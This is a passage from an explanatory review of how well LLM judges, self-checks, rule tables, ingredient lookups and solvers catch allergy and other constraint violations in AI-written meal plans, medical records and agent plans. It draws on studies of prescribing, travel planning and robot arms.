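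Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker that tested each record for requirements such as the right patient and the necessary laboratory checks. It caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%. Together, with a record flagged if either method flagged it, they caught 97%. The rules missed every wrong code and most wrong units, but the vote caught all of these. The rules caught every fault of the other types except misreported values, so the 3% that escaped both methods, about a dozen records, must all have been misreported values.

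Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for this combination. The rule-based checker could not raise a false alarm on the agents' correct records, because Ghafouri had used it to select them. Nearly all the false alarms would therefore come from the vote. The six judges' individual false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 14% and added up to 39%. If a majority means at least four of the six, each false alarm by the vote requires false alarms from at least four judges, so the vote wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the correct records.

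The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would see, because the same researcher chose the faults and wrote the rules. The test also included no cases of a drug given against a recorded allergy. Faults are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, and Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Adding more judges would help little, because they tended to miss the same faults. Combining all six raised discrimination from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85.

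### When the checker cannot see the fault

If a fault does not change the checker's input, the checker will flag the faulty version and its correct twin equally often, so its paired discrimination will be zero apart from chance. A better model or prompt would not change this.

If a menu says "pesto pasta" without listing ingredients, a checker can't tell whether the jar of pesto contains nuts. It may flag every mention of pesto because many jars do. That is sensible for someone with a severe allergy, but it also rejects nut-free pesto. To distinguish the two, the checker needs more information, such as the product name or access to an ingredient database.

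Asking the first model to list the ingredients helps only if the list is right. In the dialysis study, the chatbots printed potassium totals that met the limit but did not match the food. A model could likewise list "basil, olive oil, Parmesan" for a jar of pesto that contains cashews, and the checker would have false evidence that the dish was safe.

The checker also needs the constraint in its input. If compaction has removed any mention of the allergy and the checker reads only the summary, it can't tell that cashew pesto is unsafe for this user. Software can avoid this by giving the checker the user's original words or the entry from an allergy form.

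A model can miss faults even when it can see the evidence for them. When Mohammadi showed a model every step of the support cases and told it to check each one, its discrimination was 1.00 on faults that left the reply unchanged. When the prompt asked only whether the reply was good, the score fell to 0.69, although the model could still see every step. Wording mattered less in Ghafouri's study, where changing the instructions changed discrimination by at most 0.10.

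### Finding a problem and solving it

A flag is most useful if the checker also identifies the problem correctly and suggests a safe way to fix it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* scored these abilities separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reviewed the records of 277 patients without access to any reference works, and a clinician graded its findings. The clinician judged that 206 of the patients had a problem that needed action:

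| Result | Patients | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged a problem | 206 | 100% |
| It identified all the problems correctly | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed a fully suitable solution | 71 | 34% |

It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Across all 277 patients, its answer was completely right for 130 (46.9%).

Some of the model's solutions would have created new risks. For a severely obese woman, it correctly noted that her contraceptive pill might be less effective. But it advised her to stop taking the pill before discussing an alternative, which would have left her without contraception. The model also sometimes misidentified medicines. In three separate cases, it made different errors about Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, saying that it contained clopidogrel, that it was a calcium channel blocker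 and that it was an opioid. A model checking food could make the same kind of mistake about the ingredients in a jar of pesto, and so pass or reject it for the wrong reason.

The 100% detection rate overstates how well the model performed, because the researchers deliberately included many high-risk patients and counted a single flag as detection even if the model missed other problems. The clinician also saw the model's answers while reviewing each case, which probably increased agreement. When the researchers repeated the reviews ten times, patients the model had first cleared stayed clear only 63% of the time. The false-alarm rate may therefore be well above the reported 17%.

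A broken food exclusion should be easier to fix than a problem with a prescription, since the usual remedy is to replace the dish. But the new dish can break another exclusion, so the checker has to reread the whole corrected plan.

### Added foods and missing warnings

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared omissions with false content in medical notes that AI programs write from recorded consultations. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered a fact, which gave 495 pairs for the main test. Eight versions of an LLM judge then read each note alongside the transcript.

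Their measure of paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its twin, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score about 0.5. For a judge that answers yes or no, a value of *d* on Ghafouri's scale becomes 0.5 + *d*/2 on theirs, so 0.81 becomes about 0.9. On their scale, the eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

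In practice, a checker sees one note without the other version for comparison. The two judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The researchers explain that a judge can compare an added sentence with the transcript, but a missing sentence leaves nothing in the note to compare.

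Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and having software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable detector at the settings tested. A pipeline in which a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note worked better. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that gave similar instructions and let the model reason caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

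In one case, the best of the eight judges approved a note that left out the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and the pipeline caught the omission. This was one of ten disagreements that the researchers gave to a physician, who sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which method had given which verdict. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and even the better of the two methods missed almost two thirds of the omissions. The eight judges also had to answer without reasoning first, so current reasoning models may do better.

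Studies disagree on whether people also find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors in messages to patients. But in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested flawed chains of reasoning, both people and models found omissions the hardest errors to spot.

Almond milk in a nut-free menu is added content, which judges are good at catching. A missing warning, such as not telling the reader to choose a nut-free pesto, is an omission. Unlabelled pesto is both, because the food contains nuts but the menu doesn't mention them. Dropping the user's allergy from a summary is also an omission, so a judge that only checks whether the summary is complete would probably miss it.

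Omissions are easier to catch when the checker is told what should be present. Ghafouri's judges flagged 95% of the records with a skipped laboratory check, because the task called for one. But their discrimination on this fault was no higher than 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct records. For a meal plan, a checker could check whether the plan lists the ingredients of each sauce or packaged food, instead of whether anything is missing. None of these studies tried this on menus.

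### Can a model check its own plan?

The simplest checker is the model that wrote the plan, but it may repeat its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself.

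Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. When models checked and revised their answers over five rounds, they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set. These rates should not be applied to meal plans, because menus contain text rather than scans and much stronger models exist.

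*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text, using 37 open models on tasks from Sudoku to science questions. It measured how much more often an answer was right if a checker had accepted it. Self-checking gave the smallest improvement, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. One reason may be that some reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for another check to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their answers.

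Checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact, such as whether a jar of pesto contains cashews, takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Larger models can also have difficulty catching their own errors. According to *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting faulty maths answers when they were its own. Every checker in that comparison also had more trouble spotting errors by stronger models, so a strong model may do badly on its own work partly because its mistakes are subtle.

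Where an error appears also affects whether a model corrects it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen open models without step-by-step reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, which shows that the models were often capable of correcting it.

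This suggests giving the plan to the same model in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it. But the benefit was small for mistakes the models had made naturally. When Tsui presented those as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Planted errors may be unusually easy to recognise, while many natural ones come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

A different model may catch errors that the planning model misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% and still missed 65. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining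 two models. The study is small, software counted the matches between reported and planted errors, and many of the original records of Claude's reviews no longer exist.

Self-checking has some value, but how much varies a great deal between models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model's confidence distinguished its right answers to science questions from its wrong ones much better in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. A DeepSeek model about the size of the larger Qwen did not do as well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training in self-checking made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions. More specific questions helped less. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), they raised detection from 55% to 59% with no more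 false alarms. Self-revision had similarly mixed results in Vasileva's tests.

The best way to check the pesto depends largely on why the first model included it. If the model has not learned that many jars contain cashews, it will probably approve the dish in a new session too, so a different model is a better checker. If it has learned this but failed to apply the rule, a direct question such as "Could this pesto contain tree nuts?" may be enough for it to detect the mistake. But asking about every item separately also creates more chances for false alarms.

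## Ingredient lookups, rule tables and solvers as checks

A language model may give different answers when someone asks it twice whether a jar of pesto could contain tree nuts. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input, because it applies fixed rules or looks the answer up in a table. Hospitals use such checks to compare prescriptions with patients' recorded allergies. Finding "cashew" in a table of tree nuts is easier than working out that a menu line such as "pasta with pesto" could mean a dish with cashews in it.

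### Thirty-five items through a lookup

Suppose the person with the tree-nut allergy is also allergic to fish, and two dishes in the 35-item plan are unsafe. Thursday's dinner is pasta with jarred pesto, and the plan doesn't name a brand. Saturday's lunch is a burger with a dash of Worcestershire sauce, which traditionally contains anchovies. Software can check the plan in six steps:

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
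|---|---|---|
| Extract every food | The list includes the pesto and the Worcestershire sauce | The software reads only the names of dishes and misses the sauce in the burger recipe |
| Split compound foods | The pesto's ingredients include cashews | The software uses the traditional recipe, which has pine nuts but no cashews |
| Match names to a database | The software finds the jar the person will buy | Without a brand, it picks a nut-free pesto |
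| Map ingredients to allergen classes | Cashew is a tree nut and anchovy is a fish | The table has no row for anchovy paste |
| Reject or replace the dish | Pasta with tomato and basil | Pasta puttanesca, which contains anchovies |
| Check again | The software checks the new dish for nuts and fish | It checks only for nuts, because the old dish contained nuts |

Errors in the first four steps trigger no warning. If the Worcestershire sauce is left off the list, the software finds no fish in the burger and passes it.

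If a plan lists pesto without naming a brand, a program that only looks for forbidden ingredients will pass it, because it finds none. The software needs a third verdict, "unknown", besides "safe" and "forbidden". It can then hold the dish back until someone chooses a product, or specify a nut-free pesto itself.

*Open-KNEAD* (2026), a system that estimates nutrients from photographs of meals, has two useful safeguards. It prompts the model to list ingredients that a photograph doesn't show, such as cooking oil, sauces and dressings, and it lets the model return an empty list when no database entry matches the food. An allergy check should treat an empty list as "unknown", because otherwise it would pass foods it has no data on. The prompt for hidden ingredients would also need changing, because it covers only those high in calories and could miss a dash of Worcestershire sauce, which usually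 contains anchovies but adds almost no calories.

### Splitting 15 meals into ingredients

Language models can split compound foods into their ingredients, but they make mistakes. *Improving Personalized Meal Planning with Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on 15 meals written by GPT-4o, five each for breakfast, lunch and dinner. The meals had 101 ingredients, some of them compound foods such as chicken cacciatore. Each model had to identify the compound foods and break them down. The researchers compared the foods each model identified as compound with those marked by three nutritionists.

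| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Parts add up exactly to the food's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 89.3% | 0.894 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 0.842 | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.6% | 0.690 | 55% |

The paper names Llama-3 as the best model, but its lead over GPT-4o was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

An allergy check depends on the model listing the right ingredients, but accuracy and F1 only measure whether it recognised that a food was compound. The nutritionists also reviewed the ingredient lists, but the paper mostly describes the mistakes without counting them. The models often left out oils, seasonings and sweeteners from foods such as scrambled eggs, mixed salads and ratatouille. GPT-4o sometimes failed to break down wholewheat toast and herb-roasted salmon, and Mixtral had trouble with hummus and certain dressings.

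Some of these omissions would matter a great deal to someone with an allergy. Hummus normally contains sesame paste, wholewheat toast contains gluten, and a dressing may contain egg, mustard or anchovies. The weight test can't detect a missing ingredient like these, because a list without the sesame paste still adds up to the right weight if it has more chickpeas.

The models are old, and newer ones probably split foods better. The next step, matching each ingredient to an entry in the US government's food database, is difficult because a single search can return thousands of entries, many with identical descriptions. A search for "blueberries" found 7,928 branded entries, and about 100 entries shared the same description, so the researchers used generic entries where they could. That works for nutrients, since blueberries differ little between brands, but it discards the brand information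 that would show whether a pesto contains cashews.

GPT-4o matched ingredients to entries using a poor prompt. The model had to choose the entry that "best complements" the ingredient in flavour and cooking method, but a food can complement an ingredient without being the same food. It also had to choose an entry even if none fitted. The evaluation didn't score the matches.

### A lookup inherits earlier mistakes

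The list a lookup receives limits how many violations it can catch. Suppose the software extracts 98% of the forbidden foods, splits 85% of those correctly, matches 95% to the right entry and finds 99% in its allergen table. If the errors are independent, it catches 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 78% of the violations. A perfect allergen table would raise this to 79%, while splitting 95% of the foods correctly would raise it to 88%.

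If the model that wrote the plan also lists the ingredients, its errors in the two are unlikely to be independent. As with self-checking, the lookup can then catch the model's oversights but probably not its knowledge errors. A product label or recipe database is therefore a better source of ingredients than the model's memory.

The same weakness affects exact calculations. In a meal planner described in *LAPPI* (2025), a language model supplies the calorie value of each ingredient, and a program then selects the best combination below a calorie limit. If the model gives 150 kcal for a food that has 250, the program can add up the numbers correctly and still select a combination that exceeds the limit.

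### Eight rules for drugs and patients

Drugs are easier to look up than dishes because they have standard names and belong to known classes. *MDIA*, the medical question-answering system, uses a rule table that pairs drugs with patient conditions. When a request matches a pair, the system should refuse or add a warning. The table has eight pairs, including the diarrhoea drug loperamide with fever, the acne drug isotretinoin with pregnancy, and beta-blockers with severe asthma. A few extra rules cover matters such as how often to give an HIV drug.

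None of the eight pairs is an allergy, so the table would have no matching row if someone asked the system to translate an amoxicillin leaflet for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The model might still flag the danger. Full coverage would take far more rules, since checking the 574 drugs in Rayeed and colleagues' study against 100 conditions would require 57,400 decisions. Rules for whole drug classes reduce the work, because one rule about penicillins covers amoxicillin if another table lists amoxicillin as a penicillin.

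The developers say the rules added 2.2 points out of 100 on a test of 525 medical conversations. The score measures the general quality of the answers and doesn't count contraindicated drugs. The gain is about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each score.

A more basic flaw is that the safety check was not running when the gain was measured. The developers credit the gain to version 1.0.27, but they report that all their evaluations up to version 1.0.41 ran only the first of the system's seven components, where the check does not operate. They first tested the complete system with version 1.0.50. One grading model scored it 67.7, up from 67.4 for version 1.0.41, and another scored it 61.7, up from 57.8. Version 1.0.50 also changed how the system searched for and cited evidence, so the rule table's separate effect is unknown. A better test would run the same prescribing requests with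 and without the table and count the dangerous drugs in the answers.

The check also depends on the model. The table is fixed, but the developers implemented the check with about 150 lines of instructions, which the model has to follow to use the table.

### 101,492 drug-allergy alerts

Hospital prescribing software uses much larger tables and checks many patients. In one US healthcare network, 35.5% of patients had at least one recorded drug allergy, according to a study cited in *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*. When a doctor orders a drug that conflicts with the patient's allergy record, an alert interrupts the order, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert.

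Prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the drug-allergy alerts they received in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). They received 101,492 alerts for 9,111 patients, or about 11 per patient. An earlier review found override rates from 44% to 97% elsewhere.

| Match between the prescribed drug and the allergy | Example | Share of alerts | Overridden |
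|---|---|---|---|
| Same drug | Penicillin and penicillin | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| Same class | Codeine and morphine | 65.8% | 99.0% |
| Possible cross-reaction | Furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim | 24.5% | 98.7% |

Many alerts gave doctors little new information, since in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The most common reasons doctors selected were "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), a chart review with no action (29.1%) and essential treatment (14.8%). These menu choices are weak evidence of what the doctors thought, because some told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

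The greater danger is that doctors come to override alerts by habit, including correct ones. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts because the patients had presumably tolerated the drugs. The researchers inferred tolerance from administration records and did not check whether the patients had reacted. Doctors accepted only 1,074 alerts. Even if the hospital removed 70% of all alerts and kept those 1,074, doctors would still override 96.5% of the remaining alerts, unless fewer interruptions led them to read the alerts more carefully.

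An automatic block would prevent habitual overrides, but with these rules it would also stop many drugs that patients need. Meal-planning software can block much more freely because it can usually replace a pesto that may be unsafe with another sauce, with little downside.

### Removing forbidden foods before planning

All these checks look for violations after a model or a doctor has made a choice. Software can also remove the forbidden options beforehand. Unlike blocking words during generation, this removes the whole recipe for cashew pesto as well as the word "cashew".

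Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ShanLiangRen*, describe a meal planner in which users enter lasting restrictions, such as allergies, in a form and type their wishes for the day. GPT-5.4 turns the typed wishes into rules. The software removes everything that breaks a rule from a database of 1.55 million recipes and 64,127 ingredients, and the model composes several daily plans from what remains. A program calculates the nutrients, checks the rules again and sends any problems back to the model for small corrections.

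For each nutrient, the program measures how far the plan's amount *n* lies outside the recommended range from *L* to *U*:

deviation = max(0, *L* − *n*, *n* − *U*) / (*U* − *L*)

If the range for protein is 60 to 90 g and a plan provides 51 g, the deviation is 9/30, or 0.3. The planner tries to minimise a weighted sum of these deviations. Allergies are not part of the sum, so good nutrition can't offset a forbidden ingredient.

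On 300 test cases, a nutrition specialist found that the planner met 100% of the individual hard constraints, compared with 87.5% for GPT-5.4 on its own. The planner also kept 78.9% of the nutrients within their ranges, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.4, but took 61 seconds per plan instead of 46.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The constraint score averages over requirements that include meal structure and preferences as well as forbidden ingredients, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.4 included an allergen. The three general models also scored 87.5%, 87.5% and 75.0%, all exact multiples of 12.5%. That pattern would be unlikely if the researchers had pooled varied constraints from 300 cases, so the scores may rest on much less data.

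### Letting a solver choose the menu

A solver is a program that searches for a combination that meets every given condition. In *NutriSteppe-AI* (Salkhanova, Nabigazinova and colleagues, 2025), a solver chooses the dishes, and the language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, only interprets the request and explains the result.

In the paper's example, a moderately active man aged 45, who weighs 92 kg and is 178 cm tall, wants to lose weight and avoid fish and seafood. The software first estimates how much energy he uses at rest:

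88.36 + (13.4 × 92) + (4.8 × 178) − (5.7 × 45) ≈ 1,919 kcal a day

Multiplying by 1.55 for his activity gives about 2,975 kcal, and subtracting 500 for weight loss leaves a target of about 2,470. The solver then looks for affordable fish-free dishes that provide at least 25 g of fibre, at most 2,000 mg of sodium and at most 10% of energy from saturated fat. GPT-5.4 Nano receives the finished menu with its totals and describes it in words.

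Salkhanova and colleagues ran the system on 10,000 simulated users. No menu broke an allergen rule, and 96.8% met every constraint. The menus missed their energy targets by 11.6% on average, which would be nearly 290 kcal for this man. The solver tries to get close to the target but doesn't have to hit it.

The allergen score is perfect because the solver can't choose a food labeled in the database with a forbidden allergen. If the researchers counted violations using the same labels, as seems likely, their test couldn't detect a labeling error. Beef stew with Worcestershire sauce but no fish label could appear on this man's menu and count as a success. The simulated users were also just sets of values such as age, weight and exclusions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model interprets an allergy that someone types.

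The researchers also compared every number in the model's explanations with the solver's output and found no mismatches. But this audit didn't cover the example's most important safety claim, that fish and seafood are "fully excluded", because that sentence contains no number.

Meal optimisation takes little computing power. The optimiser in *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026) needs one variable for each food plus eight others, and a free solver finished every test problem well within the 30-second limit.

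A solver controls only the parts of a plan that it chooses. *MetaPlate* (Arefeen, Johnston and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) uses an optimiser to adjust a meal's carbohydrate, protein and fat to limit the rise in blood sugar, and a language model then picks foods to match. Dietitians found some of the early meals implausible. Their willingness to recommend the meals rose from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10 after the researchers added rules about portions and balance to the prompt. An optimiser that sets only nutrient amounts would not prevent the model from choosing cashews for someone who must avoid them.

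### One solver, three readers

Travel planning offers better evidence on how much depends on the model that reads the request. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 trips in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. A valid new itinerary existed for 375 of them, and the other 125 were impossible because a required hotel was lost. A language model read each request once to extract the requirements, then the same program, built on the Z3 solver, searched for an itinerary.

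| Model that read the request | Possible trips repaired | Impossible trips recognised | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1% | 68.0% | 84.6% |

The solver program was the same, so the differences must come from the models, which either misread requirements or produced unusable output. Errors and timeouts also counted as failures, so some of the 40 impossible trips that DeepSeek missed may not have led to bad itineraries.

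Models that plan trips without a solver do much worse on a related test. In *TREK* (2026), the source of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 produced a fully valid itinerary for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. It met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs on 50.7% of the TREK tasks, and correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible ones. These results are not directly comparable with Yuan and colleagues', because models in TREK plan a whole trip from scratch, while Yuan and colleagues started from a valid one.

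### A robot arm and a wine bottle

A model can also break a rule that is in its context and that it mentions while planning. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that control a robot arm by writing programs. In one task, the arm must put a carton of orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. The agents were tested on 32 simulated tasks with ten runs each, and a run counted as a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm.

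Although the prompt told the agent not to touch the obstacle, the agent hit it in almost two thirds of the runs with GPT-6 Astra and a library of stored skills. In the orange-juice example, the agent mentioned the bottle in its reasoning and then planned a straight path through it. The researchers attribute many collisions to the agent reusing skills from scenes without obstacles and not adapting them. Without the library, the agent hit the obstacle less often, partly because it often failed before reaching it.

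Xu and colleagues then moved the rule into separate software. The model proposes a route, and before the arm moves, a program rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The model then has to plan again. A second tool chooses a safe direction for picking up or releasing the object. The software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, so a long series of messages and images can't displace it.

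| GPT-6 Astra with stored skills | Avoided the obstacle | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt only | 34.4% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| With the contact tool | 49.4% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| With the route check | 80.0% | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| With both | 91.9% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

The agent avoided collisions more often and also completed more tasks, so the improvement didn't come from abandoning tasks. On a real robot arm controlled by GPT-5.5, the same tools raised collision avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5% over 40 trials.

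The results don't show how much of the gain came from storing the rule outside the context, because the tools also helped the agent find better routes and no version had the same tools with the obstacle's position kept only in the conversation. The check also has limits, since 8.1% of runs still had collisions. It compares a planned route with an approximate outline of the obstacle, and the arm can meet physical problems that the outline doesn't capture.

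### Where deterministic checks break down

Missing data is the most obvious problem. A manufacturer may change a recipe after the database records it, or a restaurant may not publish its ingredients. The software can return "unknown" for such a food only if its designers included that verdict.

The software may also translate the user's words into the wrong rule. "No nuts" could mean tree nuts, peanuts or both. A form with separate boxes removes the ambiguity, but users can't enter a requirement that its designers left out, such as avoiding food fried in shared oil. *CRAFT* (2026) describes the same limit in route planners, where letting users type freely makes the system easier to use but the program behind it still supports only a fixed set of constraints. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) notes that users of solver-based planners often have to revise their requests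 several times before a solution exists.

A check can miss a danger even when the ingredient list is complete. Many people allergic to cashews also react to pistachios, so a rule that names only cashews is too narrow for them. Checking a recipe also can't catch cross-contact, where traces of an allergen get into food from shared equipment or oil, because the recipe doesn't include that information about the factory or kitchen. Broader rules would cover more of these risks, but they can also produce warnings that people override. Nine in ten of the hospital alerts concerned a drug other than the one in the allergy record, and doctors overrode nearly all of them.

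A check also has no effect if the software never runs it. The MDIA developers went many versions without discovering that their evaluations bypassed the safety check. The risk is higher when the check runs only if a language model calls it, because the model can omit the call just as it can miss the allergy. The surrounding program should therefore run the check on every plan, count the verdicts, and treat a 35-item plan with only 34 verdicts as not ready to use.

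Repairs can add new violations, especially if the software replaces more than it needs to. In Yuan and colleagues' travel test, replanning the whole trip with Gemini and Z3 changed 6.6 components on average and kept 65% of the original itinerary. A conventional repair program with no language model changed one component, kept 93%, and succeeded in only one fewer of the 500 cases. If a model rewrote 35% of a 35-item meal plan to remove the pesto, it would replace about 12 items. If each new item had a 1% chance of being a violation, replacing 12 would have an 11% chance of adding at least one, compared with 1% for a single replacement. Choosing the new dishes from a filtered list reduces the risk, and checking the whole plan again catches violations the filter missed.

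Sometimes no plan can meet all the conditions. Two planners handle this while keeping the allergy rule in place. Xie and colleagues' planner shows the user which requirements conflict and prompts them to change a less important one. Salkhanova and colleagues' planner relaxes some of the other constraints and notifies the user, which happened for 3.2% of the simulated users.

A solver can also satisfy the rules in a useless way. In *LLMAP* (2025), a solver for planning errands avoided breaking constraints by skipping the stops and going straight to the finish. When the researchers also required it to complete the tasks, it did so within the time limit but broke rules about how the stops depended on one another. A meal planner could similarly avoid nuts by returning an empty menu, so it must also require a full set of meals and report a conflict when it can't provide them safely.
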